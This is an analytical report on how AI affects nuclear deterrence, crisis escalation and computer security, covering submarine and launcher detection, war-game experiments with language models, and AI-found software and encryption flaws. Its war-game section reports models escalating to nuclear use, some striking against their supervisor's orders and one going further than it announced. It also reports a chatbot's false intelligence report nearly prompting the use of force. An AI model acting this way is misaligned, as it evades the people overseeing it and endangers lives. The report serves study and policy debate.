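States protect their nuclear weapons by hiding them, hardening them, spreading them out and building more than an attacker can destroy. The United States combines underground silos, submarines and bombers, so that no single discovery exposes the whole force. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also move missiles between hiding places on large lorries, which American governments have considered politically impossible at home.

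The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, the best-known pessimists about these protections, argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* in 2017 that accurate weapons had undercut hardening and better sensors had undercut hiding. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. In *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, Press calculates that two American warheads had about a 79 per cent chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and have about a 96 per cent chance today. Attackers once had to stop at two warheads per silo because the first explosions could wreck warheads arriving later, but greater accuracy has largely removed this problem. If each warhead succeeds or fails independently, a third raises the chance to about 99 per cent. Press thinks complete disarming strikes against large sets of targets are now possible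 for the first time since the 1950s.

AI has contributed little to the improvement in attackers' ability to destroy missile silos. Silos don't move, so an attacker already knows where they are, and the gains came from better guidance. AI matters mainly for the weapons that an attacker has to find first.

### Finding launchers and submarines

The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. AI could search them for mobile launchers after training on pictures from sources such as Beijing's military parades. It would help mainly by saving time, because a launcher keeps moving after a satellite has photographed it.

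Suppose a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour, analysts need 30 minutes to spot it, and a missile takes another 30 minutes to arrive. By then the launcher could be anywhere within 40 kilometres, an area of about 5,000 square kilometres. If AI makes the analysis instantaneous, the area shrinks to about 1,260 square kilometres. If the missile also arrives in ten minutes, it shrinks to about 140. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) considers this arrival time possible for a low-flying missile from a submarine 2,000 kilometres away. Roads would reduce all these areas by limiting where the launcher can drive. But doubling the launcher's speed would quadruple each area, which would cancel the gain from instantaneous analysis.

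An attacker could do better by steering its missiles in flight. But Press notes that American nuclear weapons generally don't depend on outside signals, because a receiver would give an enemy a way to interfere with them. The attacker would also have to track every launcher in a large country at once. The defender could hide launchers under nets and bridges, move them at night or under cloud, build decoys, and, in a crisis, shoot down satellites.

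Submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks radar and most other signals. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and shipping makes the ocean noisier every year. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other. AI could combine faint traces from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for surface wakes, then send underwater drones to follow whatever it found.

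From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Pimpale thinks large fleets of satellites carrying radar and lasers could expose submarines again, though he accepts that satellites would give only glimpses and that drones would have to follow the submarines.

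Recent technical studies give more reason to doubt that AI will expose missile submarines. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) found that, of the technologies in this debate, only AI that analyses passive sonar data would improve detection. He expects gradual gains and considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz points out that underwater drones are small, have limited power and communicate poorly. Watching even the narrow passages that British and Chinese submarines use would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve as well as AI.

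*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) observes that the same sensors can also protect submarines. Russia and China keep their submarines mostly near home, where their own networks can detect pursuers. *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* (Graham and Singer) reports that China is building a five-layer system of sensors in the western Pacific, from the seabed to space. The system is meant to expose American and allied submarines, but it could also make China's own harder to hunt.

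### Missile defence and command systems

A state with good missile defences could leave some enemy weapons intact on the ground and shoot them down after launch. To do that, it would have to track perhaps hundreds of missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys and hit the warheads, all within half an hour. AI could help identify the decoys, but it would have to learn from observations of a rival's missile tests, which the rival could stage to mislead it. Decoys are also usually cheaper than interceptors. Winter-Levy cites a cost of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

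Press is more impressed by recent progress. New American naval radars are 35 times as sensitive as the old ones, so a few ships could defend an area the size of the United States. He thinks defences could stop some of the weapons that a first strike missed, though he doesn't expect an impenetrable shield. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would avoid missile defences.

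The remaining way to prevent retaliation is to stop the order from reaching the weapons. The American command network consists of more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars and airborne command posts. AI could help an attacker track the mobile parts or find flaws in the software. But some bunkers lie 700 metres underground, where they could survive a direct nuclear hit. Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on authority to retaliate if the leadership stopped responding. An attack on command systems might therefore only delay retaliation, though a delay would give the attacker more time to hunt launchers.

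### Why destroying 95 per cent is not enough

Suppose an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each of a rival's 100 warheads. On average, five would survive. If the attempts are independent, the chance that none survives is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. To have an even chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.3 per cent chance against each one.

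Real attempts to destroy warheads are correlated. Warheads on the same submarine tend to survive or be destroyed together. If one AI model analyses every image, a new kind of camouflage that works against it once may work everywhere. Suppose the attacker's system has a 90 per cent chance of working perfectly and a 10 per cent chance of containing a flaw that lets half the warheads escape. Each warhead still faces a 95 per cent chance of destruction, but the chance that none survives is now 90 per cent.

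| How the attack can fail | Average survivors | Chance that none survives | Survivors if the attack fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently for each warhead | 5 | 0.6% | About 5 |
| Independently for each of five submarines with 20 warheads | 5 | 77% | Usually 20 |
| Through one shared flaw that spares half the warheads | 5 | 90% | About 50 |

Shared errors make complete success much more likely and failure much worse. They also make the odds hard to know in advance. An attacker can't rehearse a disarming strike against the real targets. It could track a rival's launchers for years in peacetime without losing one, and still not know whether the rival was saving a better kind of decoy for war.

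Missile defence improves the attacker's odds. If it stops 80 per cent of the surviving warheads in the independent case, the chance that none gets through rises from 0.6 per cent to 37 per cent. But if the rival builds up to 300 warheads, the chance falls to 5 per cent. A state that doubts its deterrent therefore has a strong reason to enlarge its arsenal.

Theorists and policymakers have long disagreed about whether destroying only part of an enemy's nuclear arsenal has any value. Most academic theorists think that destroying 90 per cent of a large arsenal is pointless, because the other 10 per cent would still be devastating. American policymakers have long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty.

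Whether a leader would strike first depends on what they expect to happen otherwise. In peacetime, the choice in the first row of the table is between five nuclear explosions and none, and no sane leader would attack. In a crisis, the leader may fear that the rival is about to launch all 100 warheads. The first few explosions would already be a catastrophe, so harm doesn't rise in proportion to the number of warheads. If it did, striking first would look better once the leader put the chance of such an attack above 5 per cent. If five explosions were half as bad as 100, the threshold would be 50 per cent. An imperfect ability to disarm a rival is therefore unlikely to cause an attack in peacetime, but it can weaken crisis stability.

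### False beliefs and sudden advances

As long as submarines can hide, the ability to disarm a major nuclear power remains remote. But a false belief that a rival has this ability can be enough to cause alarm, as Geist and Lohn argued in 2018. Press adds that even the sceptics concede that AI will make the operators of nuclear forces less sure that their forces would survive an attack.

A state that doubts its deterrent has several ways to respond, most of them risky. According to SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), fear of being left behind may lead states to put more AI into their nuclear forces or to adopt launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's missiles have landed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect such states to take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously. Even simple precautions carry risks. Launchers that drive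 faster have more accidents, and letting local commanders fire on their own authority, in case communications fail, makes an unauthorised launch more likely.

Horowitz therefore predicts that the more confident states are that they could retaliate, the less likely they are to use AI in dangerous ways in their nuclear forces. So North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted to automate than the United States. He stresses that there is hardly any evidence yet to test this prediction.

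The attacker may hold the false belief too. Horowitz expects people to trust a new military technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and to judge it accurately only with experience. He cites an experiment in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. Those with the aid missed events that it didn't report and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who appeared with Winter-Levy, doubts that a president would trust an AI system's report that it had found all of China's nuclear weapons, but the experiment suggests that some officials might.

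The Chinese scholar Cai argues in *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence*, an essay from about 2019, that AI-enabled sensors threaten China and Russia most because both rely mainly on mobile missiles, which the sensors could help track. She adds that states often fall into "an extreme panic about being overtaken" and fail to ask whether a technology works. But she also thinks states may trust each other more in calm times if they can watch each other's missiles more closely.

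China long accepted a vulnerable arsenal and said it did not need to be certain it could retaliate. Press notes that China has changed this policy as it has grown more powerful. According to Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, the United States, China and Russia were all seeking by September 2026 to upgrade their arsenals to fill what they saw as gaps in deterrence. It is unclear how much of this is due to AI.

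A state may also fear that its rival's software could improve overnight. Winter-Levy points out that other states might never notice if the United States suddenly became much better at analysing data it already had. Submarine tracking and missile defence would be harder to improve in secret, because they need sensors, satellites and interceptors that rivals could see. A secret improvement in algorithms alone would therefore threaten mobile launchers most. Russia and China also have submarines and silos, so the improvement would not disarm them by itself, but they could become much more dependent on those other forces without knowing it.

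### What faster AI research would change

Pimpale argues in detail that AI-assisted research could leave nuclear forces vulnerable. He argues that states have kept the ability to retaliate because preventing retaliation costs too much, and he expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A state with a lead in AI could then afford dense fleets of radar satellites and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate, low-yield weapons could also reduce deaths from a first strike to tens of thousands, which might weaken the taboo against nuclear use.

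His own figures make this look harder than he suggests. In his example, a missile costs $1 million, and AI cuts the price of an interceptor a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. But he forecasts only a tenfold fall, which would make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, and the missile's owner could still add cheap decoys.

Even a tenfold fall in costs would be hard to achieve. Pimpale examines the accounts of two space-launch companies, where research, development and administration make up between half and about two thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall two- to threefold. To reach tenfold, the companies would also have to cut their remaining costs, mostly for manufacturing, to between a fifth and a third of current levels. Pimpale expects some savings there too. For example, the instruments satellites use to find their orientation can cost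 over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

He also assumes the rival's costs stay the same. Chinese models have recently trailed American ones by months, whereas a fleet of satellites or interceptors takes years to build. Unless the gap grew much wider, the rival would have AI systems that can do similar engineering before the leader had finished building, though fewer chips to run them on. Pimpale is still right to warn that states may react before anyone has built these systems, because a government that expects to lose its deterrent in ten years has reason to start expanding its arsenal now.

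Horowitz, who considers only AI designed for particular tasks, says his doubts about tracking depend on how fast AI, batteries, communications and missiles improve. If they improve faster than most experts expect, the danger grows. But faster progress could also make some nuclear uses of AI safer, because the risk of accidents is greatest while armed forces are enthusiastic about algorithms that still make serious errors.

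Some of the sceptics' conclusions would hold even if AI progressed very fast. Radar would still not penetrate seawater, missiles would still take time to arrive, hackers still could not reach a sealed letter on a submarine, and an attacker still could not test its plan on the real targets. The forecasts that nothing will threaten submarines for decades are less certain, because AI that did decades of research in a few years might invent kinds of sensor that nobody has considered. Even then, someone would have to build the sensors and place them at sea.

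Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI produces military advantages faster than threatened states can adapt. The US Navy kept its advantage during the long time the Soviet Union took to make its submarines quieter. A state can hang nets over roads or build decoys much sooner than it can build new submarines, and nets and decoys don't require advanced AI. But the state has to know it is in danger. Lalwani therefore recommends that governments bring AI specialists into nuclear planning now and check their nuclear systems for weaknesses that advanced AI could exploit.

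## Whether AI makes crises more likely to escalate

A crisis can escalate even if every nuclear weapon on both sides would survive an attack. Leaders act on reports about what the rival is doing, and AI now helps write those reports. In Schelling's model of surprise attack, peace holds only while each side thinks the chance of an unprovoked attack is below a certain threshold. AI could raise each side's estimate of that chance by supplying false information or by making a rival harder to predict. It could also lower the estimate by catching mistakes.

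### How a crisis could escalate

The simplest danger is that leaders will have too little time to think. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and officers need some of that time to confirm the warning and pass on an order, so a leader has less than 30 minutes to decide. If AI helps one side plan and launch attacks faster, the other side has even less time. Even in a slower crisis, a government that knows its rival can plan an attack in minutes may feel unable to spend a day consulting its allies.

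Automated systems could also react to each other. Suppose one state's software responds to a suspected intrusion by disabling the computers it came from. If those computers belong to a rival's armed forces, the rival's software may treat this as the start of an attack and respond in kind. This could happen even if both programs worked as designed and nobody wanted the crisis to escalate.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more. An officer with more faith in the system would have passed the warning on. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) warn that leaders advised by AI may come to approve its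 advice with so little thought that the AI is effectively in charge. That would matter more if the advice leaned towards force, and most of the experiments test whether it does.

Finally, rivals may not understand each other's AI systems. Governments spend years studying how foreign commanders think, but they can't study secret software in the same way, and even its developers may not be able to explain its choices. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites a warning from James Johnson, who studies nuclear strategy, that this opacity could undermine the careful signals on which stability depends. It also mentions experimental evidence that a nuclear threat may be more credible if an automated system backs it, because humans then have less control over whether to carry it out. A state might therefore automate to make its threats more credible.

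### The comparison with stock-market crashes

Scharre and others use the term "flash war" for a conflict that automated forces escalate before anyone can intervene. It is the military equivalent of what happened on 6 May 2010, when the American stock market lost about a trillion dollars in value and regained most of it in little more than half an hour. After a large automated sale of futures contracts, trading programs began passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded 27,000 contracts, but their net purchases were only about 200. The fall in futures prices stopped after the exchange's safeguards paused trading for five seconds.

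A flash war would in some respects be worse than a flash crash. An exchange can halt trading for everyone, and in 2010 exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, but nobody has the authority to pause two armies or the ability to undo a missile strike. Trading programs also interact millions of times a day, so their owners learn how they affect each other, whereas two rivals' military systems might interact for the first time in a crisis.

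But a flash war is also harder to start than a flash crash. Trading programs buy and sell without human approval. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) reports that seven of the nine countries with nuclear weapons have declared, in some form, that people will decide whether to use them. Ships and troops take hours or days to move, which gives leaders a chance to call them back. The analogy therefore fits cyberwarfare best, along with drones and air defences operating close together. It fits nuclear war poorly unless states connect automated warnings to weapons they intend to fire before an attack lands.

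### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the most serious recent case, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because it trusted a false intelligence report written with AI. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN, revealed that the report circulated in the military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. It said the ship, then in the Middle East, was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, summarizes CNN's account of the error. An analyst at Special Operations Command had used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts about the ship's cargo, then used AI to write the report. Aircraft were already in the air when a closer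 review found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, overstates the danger by arguing that the incident could have led to human extinction, since several more decisions would have separated a boarding from a nuclear war. Human analysts also make grave mistakes without AI, as American intelligence on Iraq's weapons showed in 2003, so a single case can't show that AI makes them more common.

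The incident does show that a chatbot's error can pass through a military bureaucracy and nearly cause the use of force. People were involved at every stage, so a promise of human involvement, like the understanding Presidents Trump and Xi reached in November 2026, would not have prevented it. Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University whom Feng interviewed, blames the habit of putting speed before verification.

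### What language models do in war games

Rivera and colleagues ran the first widely cited experiment on whether language models escalate. The models it tested are long out of date, so its results now matter mainly as history. In each game, eight copies of one model governed eight fictional nations for 14 turns, each representing a day. The models could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks and disarmament to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. Each game opened with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without safety training. They ran ten games for each combination of model and opening, or 150 in total.

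Rivera and colleagues scored every action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a significant decline in escalation later. GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10 to 26 in games that began peacefully. In those games, nuclear actions made up about 0.2 per cent of the total for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat and 7 per cent, or about 20 a game, for GPT-4-Base, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took none. GPT-4-Base's stated reason for one attack was "We have it! Let's use it." The researchers call their work a proof of concept. They conclude that escalation was hard to predict and that governments should be very cautious about letting such models make military or diplomatic decisions.

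*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) added a comparison with people. In the study, 214 national-security experts formed 48 teams that advised the president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan. The teams set rules for using a new AI weapon in the first move, and in the second they responded after it had misfired and killed Chinese militiamen. The two moves offered 21 possible actions in total. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams in the same crisis, with each model playing 80 games in each version of the experiment.

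| Players | Actions chosen about as often as by humans | Chance of an aggressive second move after an aggressive first one | Chance of an aggressive second move after a de-escalatory first one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | – | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 of 21 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 of 21 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 of 21 | 100% | 86% |

The results are more mixed than Payne's description of these models as significantly more aggressive than the humans. In the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, though GPT-4 and GPT-4o also made more use of the AI weapon for choosing targets. The models failed most clearly at imitating people. Simulated advisers hardly ever disagreed, and it made no significant difference whether the researchers described them as strict pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. Adding the president's priorities,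 which included avoiding escalation, made GPT-3.5 fire on Chinese vessels more often. Lamparth and colleagues advise against using language models as direct substitutes for human advice.

Payne's study, published in February 2026, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. The action didn't have to match the announcement, and both sides moved at the same time. To imitate accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew.

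Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times a simulated accident escalated a lesser action by GPT-5.2. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

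| Model | Games in which it reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Games in which it threatened strategic attack | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 0% | 75% |

GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and lost them all, but it became one of the most dangerous players when a deadline made defeat certain. Claude usually did what it announced at low levels of conflict, but at nuclear levels it went further than announced in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control, while Payne considers it a deliberate strategy. So one AI system can misread another even with a record of its earlier moves. Payne concludes that a model that looks safe in one setting may not be safe in another, and that such games are useful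 for studying strategy if researchers check them against human behaviour.

Other researchers have found similar behaviour. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarizes an experiment with 12 models newer than those Rivera and colleagues tested, including o1 and Claude 3.5. Some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not remove the danger. In League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), by contrast, AI players acting as two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

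### How rules and prompts shape the results

League and Dawson suspect that escalation comes from the objectives of a game rather than from the models. But they ran each version only a few times, and they let players write their own moves, whereas Payne's players chose from a menu, so they can't tell which difference mattered. Others attribute escalation to training texts, which contain far more about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis.

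Payne's rules favoured escalation. On each turn the side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. A side could win by launching an all-out nuclear attack, unless its rival launched one on the same turn, and the rules did not penalise civilian deaths. Players in one scenario were told that "success requires decisive nuclear action". The 95 per cent figure may also be slightly too high. Payne's scale ranks a threat against cities above an actual tactical strike, so counting every action at or above the tactical level may include games in which the players only made threats.

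Scoring affects the earlier results too. In games that began peacefully, GPT-4 had an average escalation score of 9.8 with no violent actions, while Llama-2-Chat scored 4.4 despite occasionally using nuclear weapons. The score adds up a player's actions, and GPT-4 took about three times as many. GPT-3.5, one of the most escalatory players, also wrote the summary of each turn's events in every game. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, describes a related danger called "escalation-through-adjudication", in which a model that decides what happens in a simulated world can make the conflict worse by itself. Matlin argues that war games with language models can expose an AI adviser's failures but can't show that it is safe to use.

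Framing can also make a model look safer than it is. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models tested took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

Human players know that nobody dies in a war game, and League and Dawson note that games push players to act in ways that real crises don't. The experts in the Taiwan scenario were often aggressive. Payne's study has no human players to compare with its models, so its rates of nuclear use are poor evidence that AI would do worse than officials in the same position. However, the American military's early attempts to replace human players with computer models also led to more nuclear use, long before language models existed. Payne suggests that fear helped to restrain Kennedy and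 Khrushchev in 1962, and that a model that reasons about nuclear war in the abstract may lack this restraint.

The most useful finding is that the goals and deadlines people set can change a model's behaviour completely. Payne's games and League and Dawson's both showed this, despite using different rules. Real governments would also give an AI adviser goals and deadlines, and in a crisis the goal would rarely be to find a compromise.

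### How AI could calm a crisis

AI may also give leaders more time. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, officers need 15 to confirm the warning, and an order to respond takes 5 to reach the forces. The leader has 10 minutes to decide. If AI confirms the warning in one minute, the leader has 24. If the rival then acquires missiles that arrive in 10 minutes, the leader has only 4, but would have none without AI. Faster analysis helps whatever the rival does. The danger comes from faster attacks, so it matters whether AI speeds up analysis or attacks more.

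Better intelligence could also prevent false alarms, though the benefit depends on automation bias, because leaders who trust a system more may act on a larger share of its false alarms. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any day of a crisis is 1 in 1,000, and a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks but gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of quiet days. Only about 9 per cent of its alarms are then real. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, about half of the alarms are real. Leaders would see far fewer false alarms but have more reason to believe each alarm. If they acted on 5 per cent of the old system's false alarms but more than 50 per cent of the new one's, the improvement would make war by mistake more likely.

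AI can also help before a crisis starts. Lamparth and colleagues note that human war games are slow and expensive, and that language models would let governments test many more ways to avoid unintended escalation. Peters (2026), in *AI in the nuclear fight?*, also thinks AI could help planners understand how conflicts escalate, as long as people still decide whether to use nuclear weapons. This use is less risky than asking AI for advice during a crisis, because planners have time to reject a bad idea. But the models would need to imitate foreign leaders well, and the models in the Taiwan experiment behaved much the same whether they were playing pacifists or sociopaths.

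Some advocates also expect machines to be calmer than frightened officials, but nobody has shown that this would make escalation less likely. Although anger can start a war, Kennedy's fear helped to prevent one during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, and Petrov's doubts helped to prevent another during a Soviet false alarm in 1983.

### How quickly tests go out of date

Payne warned in February that newer models would soon replace those in the study and might behave differently. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, and by November 2026 Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, was testing Sonnet 5.5. In this informal test, the model had to decide whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of its country's civilians, though the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Sonnet 5.5 struck in none of 32 trials when the enemy civilians were American and in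 27 of 32 when they were Chinese. Fitoussi did not find this pattern in Opus 5.5, and found only a weaker form in Haiku 5.5. The result did not fully carry over even between models that one company sells under the same version number, so findings about one year's models may not hold for the next year's.

Rare failures are especially hard to rule out. GPT-4 took no nuclear actions in the 30 games that Rivera and colleagues ran, but that result is compatible with a true rate of nearly one game in ten. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 games without a nuclear action, and they would have to start again with each new model. Computers can play that many games, and standard tests such as the one Scale AI and CSIS introduced in December 2026 make it easier to compare models, but repeating a test doesn't make it more realistic.

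Fast progress also makes armed forces choose between tested models and current ones. If approving a model takes nine months and a better one comes out every six, an army that waits for approval always uses an outdated system. Fear of falling behind a rival would push it to shorten the tests. A foreign government trying to predict what the army will do might spend a year learning how that army's AI advisers respond to threats, only to have an update it cannot see change those responses.

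## Whether AI favours attack or defence in computer security

AI is already changing what states can do to each other's computers. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had access to Anthropic's Mythos model in spring 2026. In June, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the agency's head had told him that Mythos broke into almost all American classified systems within hours. No agency has confirmed this, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. If it is even roughly true, a foreign state with a similar model could do great damage, but the NSA would also have learned which weaknesses to repair first.

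The offence-defence balance describes whether a technology makes attacking easier or harder relative to defending. In Jervis's account, the security dilemma is mildest when defence has the advantage.

### When more effort favours the defender

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that growing investment by both sides often favours attackers at first and defenders later. For example, if two small armies face each other across a long border, the defender can't cover the whole line. If both armies double, the attacker has more troops to push through the gaps. Once the defender has enough troops to fill the line, further growth on both sides makes it harder to break.

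The same reasoning applies to flaws in software. Suppose a program has ten serious flaws, and each side finds any given flaw with probability *p*, which rises as AI improves. The defender writes a fix for every flaw it finds, and a share *q* of these fixes is in place before the attack. The attacker can then use any given flaw with probability *p*(1 − *pq*), and it needs only one to get in. The table shows its chance of success.

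| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | All fixes installed in time | 90% installed in time | 50% installed in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 9% | 10% |
| 10% | 61% | 61% | 63% |
| 50% | 94% | 96% | 99% |
| 90% | 61% | 85% | Over 99% |
| 99% | 9% | 68% | Over 99% |

If users install every fix in time, the danger peaks when each side finds half the flaws and then falls as Garfinkel and Dafoe predict. If users install only half the fixes in time, the danger never falls, so better AI on both sides helps only the attacker. If they install 90 per cent in time, the danger falls eventually, but the attacker still has a two-in-three chance of success even when both sides find nearly every flaw.

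The example assumes that the two sides search independently. In practice they may use similar models and find mostly the same flaws, which helps a defender who searches first. AI can also help programmers write software with fewer flaws. Neither advantage helps much if a hospital relies on old equipment that nobody can update.

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, which offered them early access to Mythos Preview. The project later grew to roughly 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, according to Defense One (2026). The head start lasts only until attackers have a comparable model. Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in early 2026, so defenders had about that long, plus any time a company held its model back, to find flaws, write fixes and get them installed. Faster algorithmic progress speeds up finding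 flaws and writing fixes but does little to speed up installation, which may require a factory to stop its machines.

### The PHP fixes of October 2026

On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 per cent of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web. Attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw it repairs, and in this case news of the flaws had also leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* describes a widespread fear that attackers with AI would move faster than website owners. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

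By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation. This is mildly encouraging, although five days is a short time and spies could have used the flaws quietly without appearing in such reports. PHP was also a favourable case for defenders, because the fix was free and the whole industry was watching.

More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had warned in an August letter that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). They added that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Several signatories sell AI or security services and so gain from such warnings, but the PHP case suggests that their concern about time was reasonable.

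### Factoring records and new mathematics

Replacing a broken encryption system usually takes much longer than installing a software fix. Public-key cryptography lets two strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret, and banks, websites and governments depend on it. RSA, one of the main public-key systems, relies on the difficulty of factoring a very large number into its two primes. The number's length in bits is a rough measure of how strong the encryption is.

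The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026, when it was broken twice. Eric Lu of the company Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September with the help of its Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September with Claude. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude*, the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips and used otherwise idle machines. Weis said that many organizations with large numbers of such chips could now break 1024-bit keys.

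By the standard rough formula for the best published method, a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work to factor as an 896-bit one. A 2048-bit number, the size that most websites using RSA rely on, takes about a billion times as much work as a 1024-bit one. Even if better engineering cut the work tenfold every year, it would take about nine years for 2048-bit numbers to become as easy to factor as 1024-bit numbers are now. The September records are therefore a concern for old systems but are little evidence of a threat to current ones.

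A mathematical shortcut would be more dangerous, because it could weaken long keys too. In November Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA within weeks. One gets around older protections on digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The other involves factoring many such keys together. Security specialists have long advised against using keys this short, but the findings show that AI can contribute ideas as well as faster code.

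*AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, September 2026) argues that public-key encryption depends on shaky mathematical assumptions that AI might overturn. In the worst case, no public-key system would be safe. Governments could still send secret keys to their embassies by courier, as they did before the 1970s, but this would be very hard to do for online shopping.

### The warning of December 2026

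On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of codes designed to withstand quantum computers. The agency revealed that AI companies had privately reported discoveries that affected some systems in use, but it did not identify the systems. Edoardo Persichetti, who has done research in mathematical cryptography, called such a warning "quite rare" in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

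The NSA described the discoveries and quantum computing together as a "significant threat". In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other agencies found no "immediate and widespread threat". Both descriptions can be right, because some secrets stay valuable for longer than others. Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that adversaries already store encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. An informant's name may still be useful to them in ten years, when the details of a card payment would be worthless.

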